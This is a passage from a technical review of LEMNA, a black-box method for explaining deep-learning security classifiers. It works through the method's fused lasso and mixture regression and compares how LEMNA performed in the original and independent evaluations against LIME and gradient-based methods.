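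The constrained surrogate is still linear, although Guo and colleagues argue that the constraint lets it capture dependencies between features. With the grouped coefficients, deleting "not" lowers the prediction by 0.2 whether or not "worth" is still in the text. For the classifier that outputs 1 only when both words are present, LIME already gives them equal coefficients, so the constraint would change nothing.

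The fused lasso therefore assumes that neighbouring features matter about equally, not that they interact. It can still be useful when a phrase acts as a unit, because one shared coefficient is much easier to estimate from 500 samples than four separate ones, and the result varies less between runs.

### The mixture of regressions

To approximate a network that is not linear near the input, LEMNA uses a mixture regression:

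$$y_i \sim \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\beta_k \cdot x_i,\ \sigma_k^2)$$

In this model, each output comes from one of $K$ linear regressions, called components. Component $k$ has its own coefficients $\beta_k$ and noise variance $\sigma_k^2$. Its weight $\pi_k$ is the probability that a sample comes from it, and the weights add up to 1. $\mathcal{N}$ denotes a normal distribution.

Guo and colleagues also write the model as a weighted sum, $y = \sum_k \pi_k(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k)$, and Warnecke and colleagues repeat that form when describing LEMNA. Taken literally, the sum is a single linear regression whose coefficients are the weighted averages of the $\beta_k$. *MixLasso*, a paper on fitting such models, distinguishes standard mixed regression, in which exactly one component generates each response, from an additive model, which combines several. LEMNA's fitting procedure follows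 the standard version.

Fitting would be easy if one knew which component each sample came from, because one could then run a separate regression for each group. LEMNA instead uses expectation maximization (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The E-step keeps the regressions fixed and computes the probability that sample $i$ belongs to component $k$:

$$\hat z_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(y_i \mid \beta_k \cdot x_i, \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l\, \mathcal{N}(y_i \mid \beta_l \cdot x_i, \sigma_l^2)}$$

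The M-step keeps these probabilities fixed and updates the parameters. With $n_k = \sum_i \hat z_{ik}$, the updates for the weights and variances are

$$\pi_k = \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{\sum_i \hat z_{ik}\,(y_i - \beta_k \cdot x_i)^2}{n_k}$$

LEMNA updates the coefficients $\beta_k$ by minimising the squared error for component $k$ under the fused lasso constraint. It repeats both steps until the components barely change.

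These updates maximise the expected log-likelihood, which, apart from a constant, equals

$$Q = \sum_{k}\sum_{i} \hat z_{ik}\left[\log \pi_k - \log \sigma_k - \frac{(y_i - \beta_k \cdot x_i)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right]$$

The version in the LEMNA paper's appendix has $\log \pi_k$ in place of $\log \sigma_k$ and omits the 2. This must be a misprint, because an infinitely large variance would maximise the printed expression. The paper's update formulas match the corrected expression.

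### One round of EM

A made-up example with one feature illustrates the steps. Let $x$ be the number of padding bytes left in a copy, from one to four. Suppose the network outputs 0 when one or two remain, 0.6 when three remain and 0.8 when all four remain. LEMNA fits two components, which start with slopes of 0.05 and 0.15, equal weights and variances of 0.04.

| $x$ | Output $y$ | Prediction of component 1 | Prediction of component 2 | $\hat z_{i1}$ | $\hat z_{i2}$ |
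|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last two columns show the result of the E-step. For $x = 3$, the errors of the two components are 0.45 and 0.15. Their normal densities are proportional to $e^{-0.45^2/0.08} = 0.08$ and $e^{-0.15^2/0.08} = 0.75$, so component 2 gets a probability of $0.75/0.83 = 0.90$.

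In the M-step, the columns of probabilities add up to 1.41 and 2.59, so the new weights are 0.35 and 0.65. The fused lasso has no effect on a single feature, and each slope follows from a weighted regression through the origin. For component 2, this gives

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\sum_i \hat z_{i2}\, x_i y_i}{\sum_i \hat z_{i2}\, x_i^2} = \frac{4.77}{25.4} = 0.188$$

The slope of component 1 stays at about 0.05, and the variances fall to 0.025 and 0.022. A second round brings the slopes to 0.004 and 0.194, and they approach 0 and 0.2 in further rounds. Component 1 then describes the copies with one or two padding bytes, and component 2 describes those with three or four.

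Guo and colleagues describe the coefficient update slightly differently, as a separate regression for each component on only the samples that the E-step assigned to it. If LEMNA assigned each sample entirely to its more probable component, the slopes would reach 0 and 0.2 in the first round.

The result depends on the initial guess. If both components start with the same slope and variance, they fit every sample equally well, so they remain identical in every round and end up as a single regression with a slope of 0.167. *MixLasso* notes more generally that EM is prone to spurious local optima. LEMNA's explanations can therefore vary between runs because of both the choice of samples and the starting point.

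### Where the nonlinearity comes from

Several doubts about this design follow from the printed equations and settings alone, without any experiment. One concerns the weights $\pi_k$, which are the same for every input. The mixture's average prediction is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \sum_k \pi_k\,(\beta_k \cdot x) = \Bigl(\sum_k \pi_k \beta_k\Bigr) \cdot x$$

which is linear in $x$, however many components there are. In the padding example, both components end with a weight of 0.5, so the average prediction is $0.1x$.

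| $x$ | Network's output | Single regression through the origin | Mixture's average | Better-fitting component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The mixture's average approximates the network less accurately than a single regression does. The better-fitting component matches the network perfectly, but selecting it requires knowing the network's output first. The nonlinearity comes entirely from this selection, because the E-step assigns samples to components by comparing the network's output for each sample with each component's prediction.

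Using the output to select a component is acceptable when explaining the original input, whose output is known. With all four padding bytes present, the output of 0.8 identifies component 2, whose slope of 0.2 equals the drop in output when one byte is removed. A single regression with an intercept and no proximity kernel would give a slope of 0.3. Here the mixture does what Guo and colleagues designed it to do. But LEMNA's surrogate predicts the network's output on a new input much less accurately, and its measured error depends on whether the predictions come from the average of the components or from a component selected using the known output.

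Guo and colleagues state that, given enough data, a mixture regression can approximate linear and nonlinear decision boundaries almost perfectly. In a related paper, *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (2018), Guo, Huang and colleagues make a similar claim about any learning model and add that a mixture can approximate any probability density. Being able to approximate any density does not imply being able to approximate any model, because a mixture with fixed weights can match the overall distribution of a network's outputs without matching each output to its input. A mixture of experts, whose weights depend on $x$, could learn to use component 1 for inputs with up to two padding bytes and component 2 for inputs with more.

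The choice of component also matters more when there are many features. With 200 bytes, many different sets of coefficients add up to the correct output for the original sequence, so a component can fit that sequence exactly and still be wrong about the effect of removing a byte. LEMNA must therefore also check how well a component fits the nearby copies. Guo, Huang and colleagues also explain an input with one component, but they acknowledge that one is not always enough and suggest combining the coefficients of several.

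### Two extreme thresholds and too few samples

For the function-start network, Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001. The jumps between neighbouring coefficients add up to at most $S$, so no two of the 200 coefficients can differ by more than 0.0001. If the regression uses 1 for a byte that is present and 0 for one that LEMNA has blanked, the coefficients must average about 0.005 to reproduce an output of 0.99 for the complete sequence. The maximum difference of 0.0001 is about 2 percent of that average.

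If this is how LEMNA works, the explanation contains hardly any information about the network beyond its output for the original sequence. Another network that also output 0.99, but for entirely different reasons, would receive nearly the same coefficients. LEMNA could still rank the bytes by the tiny differences that remain. However, when $S$ is very small, the best fit generally puts all the change that $S$ allows into one jump between neighboring coefficients. All bytes before some position would then share one coefficient and all later bytes another, so LEMNA could not produce the graded ranking of individual bytes in Guo and colleagues' illustration.

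Guo and colleagues' explanation of how they set $S$ makes sense only if $S$ is a threshold, though perhaps the program uses 0.0001 as the strength of a penalty, which would leave the coefficients almost free. They set $S$ to 10,000 for their other classifier, which detects malicious PDF files, and explain that its features are relatively independent. As a penalty strength, 10,000 would force those features together, the opposite of what they intended.

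A threshold of 10,000 has practically no effect. The PDF classifier has 135 features, so the 134 differences between adjacent coefficients could average about 75, even though the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1. LEMNA is then an ordinary mixture of linear regressions. Switching off the fused lasso is reasonable here because the order of the features in the table is arbitrary, so adjacent ones may be unrelated.

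However, the mixture can have more parameters than there are samples to fit them. Guo and colleagues count $K(2 + M)$ parameters: a weight, a variance and $M$ coefficients for each component. That makes 822 parameters for the PDF classifier and 1,212 for sequences of 200 bytes, both fitted to 500 samples. If the samples divide evenly among the six components, each component has about 83 samples, fewer than its number of coefficients. Many different sets of coefficients would then fit the samples equally well, and the ranking could depend on where the fitting started.

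A tight threshold avoids this by leaving each component with little more than one free coefficient, but then the coefficients give little information about individual bytes. The two published settings are at opposite ends of this trade-off. A moderate threshold might allow a few well-estimated blocks of bytes, and more samples would help in either case. Guo and colleagues report that LEMNA is not sensitive to $N$, $K$ or $S$. If that held even between a threshold that makes all coefficients equal and one that leaves them free, it would be unclear what the fused lasso contributes.

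The PDF classifier raises another difficulty because its features are all zeros and ones. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, so samples made this way contain no information about that feature's effect. Yet LEMNA's explanation for one harmless file includes the absence of JavaScript objects among the five most important features. Either LEMNA also changed zeros to ones when making the samples, or the coefficient for that feature did not come from the network's behaviour.

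### The missing sparsity term

"Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso" (Tibshirani and colleagues, 2005) introduced the fused lasso, which gets smoothness by limiting the jumps between adjacent coefficients. It gets sparsity from the ordinary lasso's limit, which sets irrelevant coefficients to zero. The constraint printed in the LEMNA paper contains only the limit on jumps.

Breheny, in *High dimensional data analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, gives both penalties and a small example that shows the difference. The data are nine values, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and each has its own coefficient $\theta_j$. The aim is to minimise

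$$\tfrac12\sum_{j}(y_j - \theta_j)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\theta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_{j} |\theta_j - \theta_{j-1}|$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_2 = 1/2$, the total is 1.5 if every coefficient is zero and 1 if the coefficients copy the data. The minimum is 0.75, reached when the middle three coefficients are $2/3$ and the other six are $1/6$. This solution identifies the right block but gives the six irrelevant positions a nonzero coefficient, because only jumps are penalized. Raising $\lambda_1$ to $1/6$ makes those six coefficients exactly zero and reduces the middle three to $1/2$.

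LEMNA keeps its explanations short by reporting only the highest-ranked features. This works badly when a block of adjacent features has equal coefficients. If 12 consecutive bytes share the highest coefficient and the explanation reports only five features, the choice among them is arbitrary. A reader could not tell whether the seven omitted bytes mattered less or were tied with the five reported.

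Warnecke and colleagues give an example in which LEMNA explained a detector of software vulnerabilities. The explanation spread relevance over so much of the code that they called it unsharp, which they attributed to a lack of sparsity. One example is not enough to establish that the missing term was responsible, but this is the kind of result one would expect without it.

Adding the term would not have required a new kind of model, because *A globally convergent algorithm for lasso-penalized mixture of linear regression models* (Lloyd-Jones, Nguyen and McLachlan, 2016) had already combined a mixture regression with a lasso penalty.

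### The released code

Guo and colleagues' public repository, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, implements LEMNA for the function-start network. The README first describes the implementation as a "mixture regression model with fused lasso", but later describes the contents of the `lemna` folder as "the model of Fused LASSO regression", without mentioning a mixture.

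The code relies on an R package, documented in *genlasso 1.6.1*, that computes fused-lasso solutions for a linear regression over a range of penalty strengths. The package needs a special algorithm because blocks of coefficients have to change together. In Breheny's example, an algorithm that starts with all coefficients at zero and adjusts one at a time never moves any of them, because raising a single coefficient creates two new jumps, and the penalty they add is at least as large as the improvement in fit.

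A mixture of six regressions would need further code around this package, to assign the samples and repeat the fit for every component. If the program instead calls the package once for each explanation, as the second description suggests, most of the doubts about LEMNA's design change:

- The surrogate is a single linear regression, so it has no means of representing nonlinearity, not even through the selection of a component.
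- It has 200 coefficients for 200 bytes instead of 1,212 parameters. With 500 samples, this is a much more reasonable number.
- The program chooses a solution from a range of penalty strengths, so the setting $S = 0.0001$ has no direct counterpart.

The README mentions no sparsity penalty for sequences. Its example for the PDF classifier uses a Dirichlet process mixture instead of LEMNA with $S = 10{,}000$.

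It is unclear from the README whether the released LEMNA program fits one regression or six, so researchers who use it as a baseline may not be comparing against the published algorithm. They should check the Python files and state which version they ran.

### What "for recurrent networks" amounts to

LEMNA is a black-box method, so it does not use a recurrent network's hidden state. Warnecke and colleagues list LIME and LEMNA as applicable to feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks. LEMNA differs from LIME in assuming that adjacent input features should have similar coefficients.

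LEMNA loses little by ignoring the hidden state itself. If the network starts every sequence with the same hidden state, its output depends only on the sequence, and a black-box method can in principle learn everything about that relationship from queries. LEMNA is limited by its surrogate, which must represent whatever behavior the hidden state makes possible.

Memory allows a network to combine elements that are far apart. In the sentence "I would not, whatever the salesman tells you, call it worth the price," the network may need "not" and "worth" together, although seven words separate them. The fused lasso has no term that links the two. It even discourages the correct explanation, because giving each of the two words a coefficient of 0.3 and all others zero creates four jumps of 0.3, a total of 1.2. Giving 0.3 to both words and the seven between them creates only two jumps, a total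 of 0.6. A tight threshold therefore pushes LEMNA to attribute the output partly to "the salesman tells you".

The mixture can separate copies with both words from copies missing one if their outputs differ enough. But several other pairs of words may produce similar outputs, and the mixture doesn't indicate which words put a copy into a component.

Programs have the same kind of distant dependencies. A network might recognise the start of a function partly from the instruction that ended the previous one, even with a long run of padding between them. The padding bytes immediately before a function start, by contrast, suit LEMNA's assumption particularly well. Whether a local surrogate should treat neighbours as a group therefore depends on the particular network and task, not just on whether the network is recurrent.

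### The Bayesian mixture with elastic nets

Some of the same researchers developed a related method that describes a whole model as well as single outputs. *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied an early version to classifiers of newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. Guo, Huang and colleagues presented the later version, DMM-MEN, and tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits and images of clothing.

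DMM-MEN also fits a mixture of linear regressions, but the user sets only an upper limit $J$ on the number of components. A procedure called stick-breaking divides up the total weight of 1. The first component takes a random fraction $u_1$, the second takes a fraction $u_2$ of what remains, and so on:

$$\pi_j = u_j \prod_{l=1}^{j-1} (1 - u_l)$$

If the first three fractions are all one half, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Components that the data do not support end up with little weight.

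DMM-MEN replaces the fused lasso with the elastic net, which penalises both the absolute values of the coefficients and their squares. The elastic net tends to include or exclude correlated features together, wherever they are in the input. Each component can have its own strengths for the two penalties, so one may behave like a lasso, with few nonzero coefficients, and another like ridge regression, with many small ones. DMM-MEN estimates its parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly draws random parameter values in proportion to how well they fit the data and the prior assumptions.

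DMM-MEN fits the regressions to $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, where $y$ is the network's output probability. This quantity can take any value, so the surrogate's predictions always convert back to probabilities between 0 and 1. An output of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.99 becomes about 4.6.

The method builds its global explanation from many real inputs of one class instead of altered copies of a single input. Inputs that share a component share its coefficients, so the user only has to inspect a few lists of important features. The method explains an individual output with the component that best approximates the network near that input. As in LEMNA, the mixture weights do not depend on the input, so the average prediction on the transformed scale is linear.

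## How LEMNA performs on security classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two kinds of classifier and found it far better than LIME. LIME outperformed LEMNA in an independent test the following year.

### The two classifiers

The function-start detector is a bidirectional recurrent network with 8 hidden units. Guo and colleagues compiled a standard collection of 2,200 programs at four optimisation levels, O0 to O3, and trained a separate network for each level. At higher levels, the compiler rearranges the code more to make it run faster, which makes function starts harder to recognise. At O0, 95 percent of functions begin with the bytes `55 89 e5`, but at O2 and O3 only 30 percent match a well-known pattern.

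The PDF classifier is a feedforward network with three hidden layers. It receives 135 yes-or-no features of a file, such as whether the file contains JavaScript, and labels it malicious or benign. The dataset contains 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign files.

All five networks had precision and recall above 98 percent on the 30 percent of the data held back for testing. The function-start detectors also had 99.99 percent accuracy, but very few bytes start a function, so a network that never found one would also have high accuracy.

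### Error at the explained input

One of the experiments compared the output of each network with the prediction of the surrogate. For each of $n$ test inputs, Guo and colleagues fitted a surrogate and recorded its prediction $\hat p_i$ for that same input. They then calculated the root mean square error against the network's output $p_i$:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \hat p_i)^2}$$

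| Network | LIME | LEMNA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 | 17.5 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 | 7.8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 | 13.5 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 | 15.9 |
| Malicious PDFs | 0.1178 | 0.0264 | 4.5 |

*LEMNA: Explaining Deep Learning based Security Applications* describes LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller than LIME's for both the function-start and PDF classifiers. This is roughly right for function starts, but on PDFs the error is only about 4.5 times smaller.

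A bigger problem is that the measure compares each surrogate with the network only at the input the surrogate was built to explain. A surrogate that ignored every feature and always returned the network's output for that input would have zero error. So would Kernel SHAP, whose surrogate has to match the network there. Yet Guo and colleagues report that SHAP did worse than LIME on their classifiers, so they evidently did not consider a perfect match at that one input enough.

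The measure is especially lenient towards LEMNA if the prediction comes from whichever of its six regressions fits the input best. If the six predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the closest would always be within 0.1 of the network's output. That is better than any of LIME's results in the table, and it would hold even if all six sets of coefficients were meaningless. The paper does not make clear whether the predictions came from one regression or from the average of all six.

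The low errors in the table show only that LEMNA's surrogate is close to the network's output at one point. Testing whether a surrogate describes the network near an input would require comparing the two on altered copies of the input that were not used in the fit.

### Removing, transplanting and keeping features

The other experiments tested the explanations themselves. Guo and colleagues took the highest-ranked features of an input and altered the input in three ways. For a malicious PDF whose explanation lists its JavaScript markers, the tests work as follows:

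- **Remove.** Set the JavaScript markers to zero and leave the rest of the file's features alone. If the explanation is right, the label should change to benign.
- **Transplant.** Copy the values of the JavaScript markers into a randomly chosen benign file. The classifier should now label that file malicious.
- **Keep only.** Keep the JavaScript markers and give all the other features random values. The label should still be malicious.

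The score is the percentage of altered inputs that receive the original label. It should be low for the removal test and high for the other two.

The tests can disagree because the removal test checks whether the listed words are necessary for the label, while the keep-only test checks whether they are sufficient. For the classifier that needs both "not" and "worth" to label a review negative, an explanation that lists only "not" passes the removal test, since deleting that word changes the label, but fails the keep-only test. If either word is enough, the same explanation fails the removal test and passes the keep-only test. An explanation has to list both words to pass both tests on both classifiers.

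On the function-start detectors, at most 25 percent of inputs kept their original label after Guo and colleagues removed the five bytes LEMNA ranked highest, which are 2.5 percent of a 200-byte sequence. Almost none kept it after they removed the top 35. When they transplanted the top five features of a PDF into other files, 75 percent of those files changed label. When they kept only the top five features of an input, the label stayed the same in 85 to 90 percent of cases. LEMNA did better than both LIME and randomly chosen features in all three tests, and on the PDF classifier LIME did no better than random.

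These results are stronger evidence than the error table because they depend on which features LEMNA ranked highest. They also suggest that the program that produced them probably didn't apply the threshold of $S = 0.0001$ as printed. Doing so would have made all 200 coefficients nearly equal, and such an explanation could hardly have picked out five bytes that matter this much. The program may instead have used $S$ as, for example, the strength of a penalty.

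However, the random baseline is easy to beat on function starts. The informative bytes usually lie right beside the start, and five bytes chosen at random from 200 include at least one of the nearest eight less than a fifth of the time. A more demanding baseline would pick the five bytes closest to the function start. Without it, it is unclear how much of LEMNA's success comes from learning about the network and how much from choosing bytes in the right area.

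All three tests also produce off-distribution inputs. A file with random values for 130 features doesn't resemble any real PDF, but the classifier still has to label it. If it labeled such files "malicious", every malicious file would pass the keep-only test regardless of which features the explanation listed.

### What the sensitivity test leaves out

Guo and colleagues repeated the tests on the O0 detector with other settings, using the top 25 bytes each time.

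| Altered copies $N$ | Regressions $K$ | Threshold $S$ | RMSE | Remove | Transplant | Keep only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0102 | 5.79% | 93.94% | 98.04% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0118 | 5.94% | 94.32% | 98.18% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 5.80% | 93.71% | 97.89% |
| 500 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.0114 | 5.83% | 93.21% | 97.73% |

The results hardly change, so a user would not need to tune these settings carefully within this range. But the table does not include a single regression ($K = 1$) or a version without the fused lasso, the two comparisons that would show whether LEMNA's additions to LIME explain its better scores. The advantage could come from the mixture, the fused lasso or some other difference between the two programs.

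### A function start that the network missed

Two sequences from the O0 programs show what an analyst can learn from LEMNA. Both contain the start of the same utility function, which opens with `31 ed 5e`.

| Bytes around the function start | Did the network find it? | Bytes that LEMNA ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| `e9 00 f9 ff ff 31 ed 5e` | Yes | `ed 5e` |
| `e9 50 fd ff ff 31 ed 5e` | No | `50 fd` |

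In both sequences, `e9` begins a jump instruction and the next four bytes give its destination. Guo and colleagues say the network was misled because the jump in the second sequence almost always occurs in the middle of a function. But the first sequence has a jump in the same place, so a jump alone cannot explain the error. The sequences differ only in two bytes, `00 f9` in the first and `50 fd` in the second, and LEMNA singled out `50 fd` in the sequence the network got wrong. Replacing `50 fd` with `00 f9` and querying the network again would test whether those bytes caused the error.

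Many of the other explanations match what experts already know. For example, LEMNA highlighted `55 89 e5` at the start of an O0 function and the padding that compilers insert between functions. Such a match is reassuring about the network only if the explanation is faithful. It is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because almost any accurate detector of O0 functions would have to use a pattern that occurs in 95 percent of them.

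### Retraining the networks on their errors

Guo and colleagues also used LEMNA to repair the networks. For each misclassified input, they identified the five features most responsible for the error, replaced them with random values and added a few of these altered copies to the training data. In the missed function start, for instance, they replaced `50 fd` with random bytes so that the network would learn to rely on `31 ed 5e` instead. They retrained each network for 40 epochs, or passes through the data.

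| Network | Missed before | Missed after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Function starts, O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| Malicious PDFs | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Total errors fell from 445 to 227 on function starts and from 41 to 15 on PDFs. But the errors the researchers corrected appear to come from the same test data as the counts in the table. If so, the retraining data included near-copies of the test inputs, and the improvement on new programs could be smaller.

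The experiment also had no control group. Randomising five features chosen by LIME, or five chosen at random, would also have given the network more examples of the inputs it got wrong. Another 40 epochs of training might have helped even without new examples. The table shows that the whole procedure reduced errors, but not that LEMNA's explanations were necessary for the reduction.

### An independent test on four security systems

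Warnecke and colleagues compared LIME, LEMNA and SHAP with three white-box methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. They applied all six to their own versions of four published security systems:

- **Drebin+** is a feedforward network that detects Android malware from thousands of features, such as the permissions an app requests.
- **Mimicus+** is modelled on Guo and colleagues' PDF classifier and uses the same 135 features, but has two hidden layers of 200 neurons.
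- **DAMD** is a convolutional network that detects Android malware from the app's complete sequence of instructions, which can have more than 500,000 elements.
- **VulDeePecker** is a recurrent network that looks for security flaws in snippets of C and C++ code, each 50 tokens long.

The table gives their results on the four criteria they report separately for each system. It leaves out SHAP and plain gradients.

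| Criterion | System | LIME | LEMNA | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (lower is better) | Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| | Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| | DAMD | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| | VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.574 | 0.625 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | Drebin+ | 0.757 | 0.681 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| | Mimicus+ | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
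| | DAMD | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| | VulDeePecker | 0.745 | 0.416 | 0.839 | 0.827 |
| Stability (higher is better) | Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.421 | 1 | 1 |
| | Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 1 | 1 |
| | DAMD | 0.040 | 0.016 | 1 | 1 |
| | VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds per explanation | Drebin+ | 0.031 | 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| | Mimicus+ | 0.028 | 2.6 | 0.00005 | 0.000002 |
| | DAMD | 0.74 | 690 | 0.69 | 0.013 |
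| | VulDeePecker | 0.030 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.029 |

Warnecke and colleagues measured **accuracy** by removing the highest-ranked features one after another and recording the network's score for the original class. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so an explanation that ranks the important features first gets a low number. LIME did better than LEMNA on all four systems, including the recurrent network. On DAMD, removing the features that either method ranked highest barely affected the network. This is unsurprising, since 500 altered copies are too few to show which of several hundred thousand instructions matter.

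**Sparsity** measures how few features an explanation marks as relevant. Warnecke and colleagues scaled the relevance values to lie between −1 and 1, calculated the proportion within a distance $r$ of zero, and took the area under this curve as $r$ goes from 0 to 1. The area equals one minus the average size of the relevance values. LEMNA scored 0.416 on VulDeePecker, so the average token had 58 percent of the maximum possible relevance, which the researchers attribute to the fused lasso. In one malicious Android app, LRP assigned a relevance above 0.2 to 14 instructions, while LEMNA did so for 2,048, too many for an analyst to read through.

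**Stability** is the average overlap between the top ten features in different runs, or the top 50 for DAMD. Neither black-box method reached 0.5 on any system. The white-box methods don't sample randomly, so they give the same result every time.

**Efficiency** is the time per explanation on an ordinary processor. LEMNA took between about 90 and 930 times as long as LIME, and needed about an hour for the largest Android app. The difference comes entirely from fitting the surrogate, because both methods used 500 altered copies and the times exclude making them and querying the network. Warnecke and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for LEMNA, and a specialised one might narrow the gap. Their LEMNA times for Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker are still somewhat shorter than the 10 seconds Guo and colleagues reported.

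### Benign files and hidden models

The other two criteria are completeness and robustness, for which the researchers give no separate scores for LIME and LEMNA.

A method is complete if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every input. Black-box methods have trouble explaining benign apps. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, so deleting them from malware usually changes the label. Deleting features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious, so nearly all of its altered copies receive the same label and the regression has little variation to fit.

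Warnecke and colleagues counted an input as explainable if at least 5 percent of its altered copies received the opposite label. Only about a third of benign apps met this standard for Drebin+, and only 2.8 percent did for DAMD. The share was higher for Mimicus+ (73.5 percent of benign files) and VulDeePecker (90.5 percent of harmless snippets).

This standard may be too strict for LIME and LEMNA, because both can fit the network's probabilities instead of its labels. If deleting a feature lowers the probability of "benign" from 0.99 to 0.90, the regression can detect the feature's effect even though the label stays the same. Fitting probabilities does not help when the probability stays at 0.99 whatever LIME or LEMNA deletes.

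Robustness here means resistance to deliberate deception. Slack and others had shown how to fool LIME and SHAP with a model that recognises altered copies by their unnatural appearance. The model applies a biased rule to real inputs and a harmless one to the copies. Because LIME and SHAP learn only from the copies, their explanations describe the harmless rule. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the same attack would work on LEMNA. They rated all six methods weak on robustness because other attacks can manipulate white-box explanations. Many of these attacks, however, would need adapting to work on programs without breaking the code.

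### The case for white-box methods

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP because both did well on every criterion except robustness. Averaged over the four systems, their accuracy scores were 0.431 and 0.454 (lower is better), compared with 0.582 for LIME, 0.702 for LEMNA and 0.823 for SHAP. Plain gradients were just as stable and nearly as sparse, but they scored about 0.86 for accuracy on both DAMD and VulDeePecker, so they often missed the features that mattered.

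The speed advantage is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a time of under 50 milliseconds for both recommended methods, but the paper's table shows that integrated gradients took 0.3 seconds on average, longer than LIME's 0.21 seconds. However, LIME's figure excludes the time taken by 500 queries to the network.

The accuracy test also suits integrated gradients because, except on DAMD, it removed features by setting them to zero, the usual baseline from which integrated gradients measures a feature's contribution. A test that replaced features with typical values from other files might rank the methods differently.

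On VulDeePecker, LIME was marginally more accurate than integrated gradients, but the two often highlighted different code. One snippet copies 100 characters into a space reserved for 50. LIME highlighted `memmove`, the call that does the copying. Integrated gradients highlighted `wmemset`, an earlier call that fills the source text, which LIME scored as evidence against a flaw. LIME's answer is closer to where a programmer would locate the flaw, but the network may have learned to rely on `wmemset`. Warnecke and colleagues suspected that this network had overfitted its training data, because the explanations gave so much weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs.

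For analysts without access to the network, they recommend LIME or model stealing, in which the analyst queries the network on many inputs, trains a copy on its outputs and then applies a white-box method to the copy. In their test, LRP's top ten features for the copy and for the original overlapped by about 70 percent on Drebin+ and 55 percent on Mimicus+. They considered this better than using a black-box method, but it requires unlimited queries, and up to half of the listed features may still be wrong for the original network.

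### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly on the PDF data. Guo and colleagues found that LIME did no better than random, which they attributed to the many zeros in the feature vectors making the classifier's output hard to approximate. Warnecke and colleagues used the same 135 features and found that LIME performed close to integrated gradients and much better than LEMNA.

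Different settings for LEMNA are unlikely to be the cause. Warnecke and colleagues used three regressions instead of six and, for sequences, a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. In the sensitivity table, using four regressions or a threshold of 0.001 made almost no difference. On PDFs, both groups used a threshold of 10,000 and 500 altered copies.

The programs are a more likely cause. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own versions of both LIME and LEMNA, and a fault in their LEMNA could have lowered its scores. Guo and colleagues found that LIME did no better than random on 135 yes-or-no features, which suggests that something was wrong with their setup, because LIME had recovered individual words well in earlier tests. Running both groups' programs on the same network would be the simplest way to find out.

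Warnecke and colleagues did not test function-start detection, where the important bytes tend to be adjacent and the fused lasso is most likely to help. Their results therefore do not contradict LEMNA's success on that task, but they undermine the broader claim that LEMNA suits security classifiers or recurrent networks in general. LEMNA did worse than LIME on the one recurrent network they tried and on the PDF classifier that LEMNA's designers had chosen themselves.

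LEMNA and integrated gradients partly agree about what the PDF classifiers had learned. In all four explanations that Guo and colleagues print, LEMNA lists the same five features, including two JavaScript markers and a mismatch in the file's record of the software that produced it. Integrated gradients also identified JavaScript and the mismatch as leading features of Mimicus+. Warnecke and colleagues found JavaScript in 88 percent of the malicious files and only 6 percent of the benign ones, so an attacker might escape detection just by hiding it. Guo and colleagues had already illustrated this weakness with a malicious file whose disguised JavaScript their classifier missed.

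### A comparison from 2026

In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) compared LIME and LEMNA again while testing XSEC, their self-explaining classifier. XSEC learns typical patterns for each class, each based on a few features. It classifies an input by its similarity to these patterns and explains the prediction by listing the features behind the closest matches. XSEC can explain only its own predictions, so using it means replacing the existing network.

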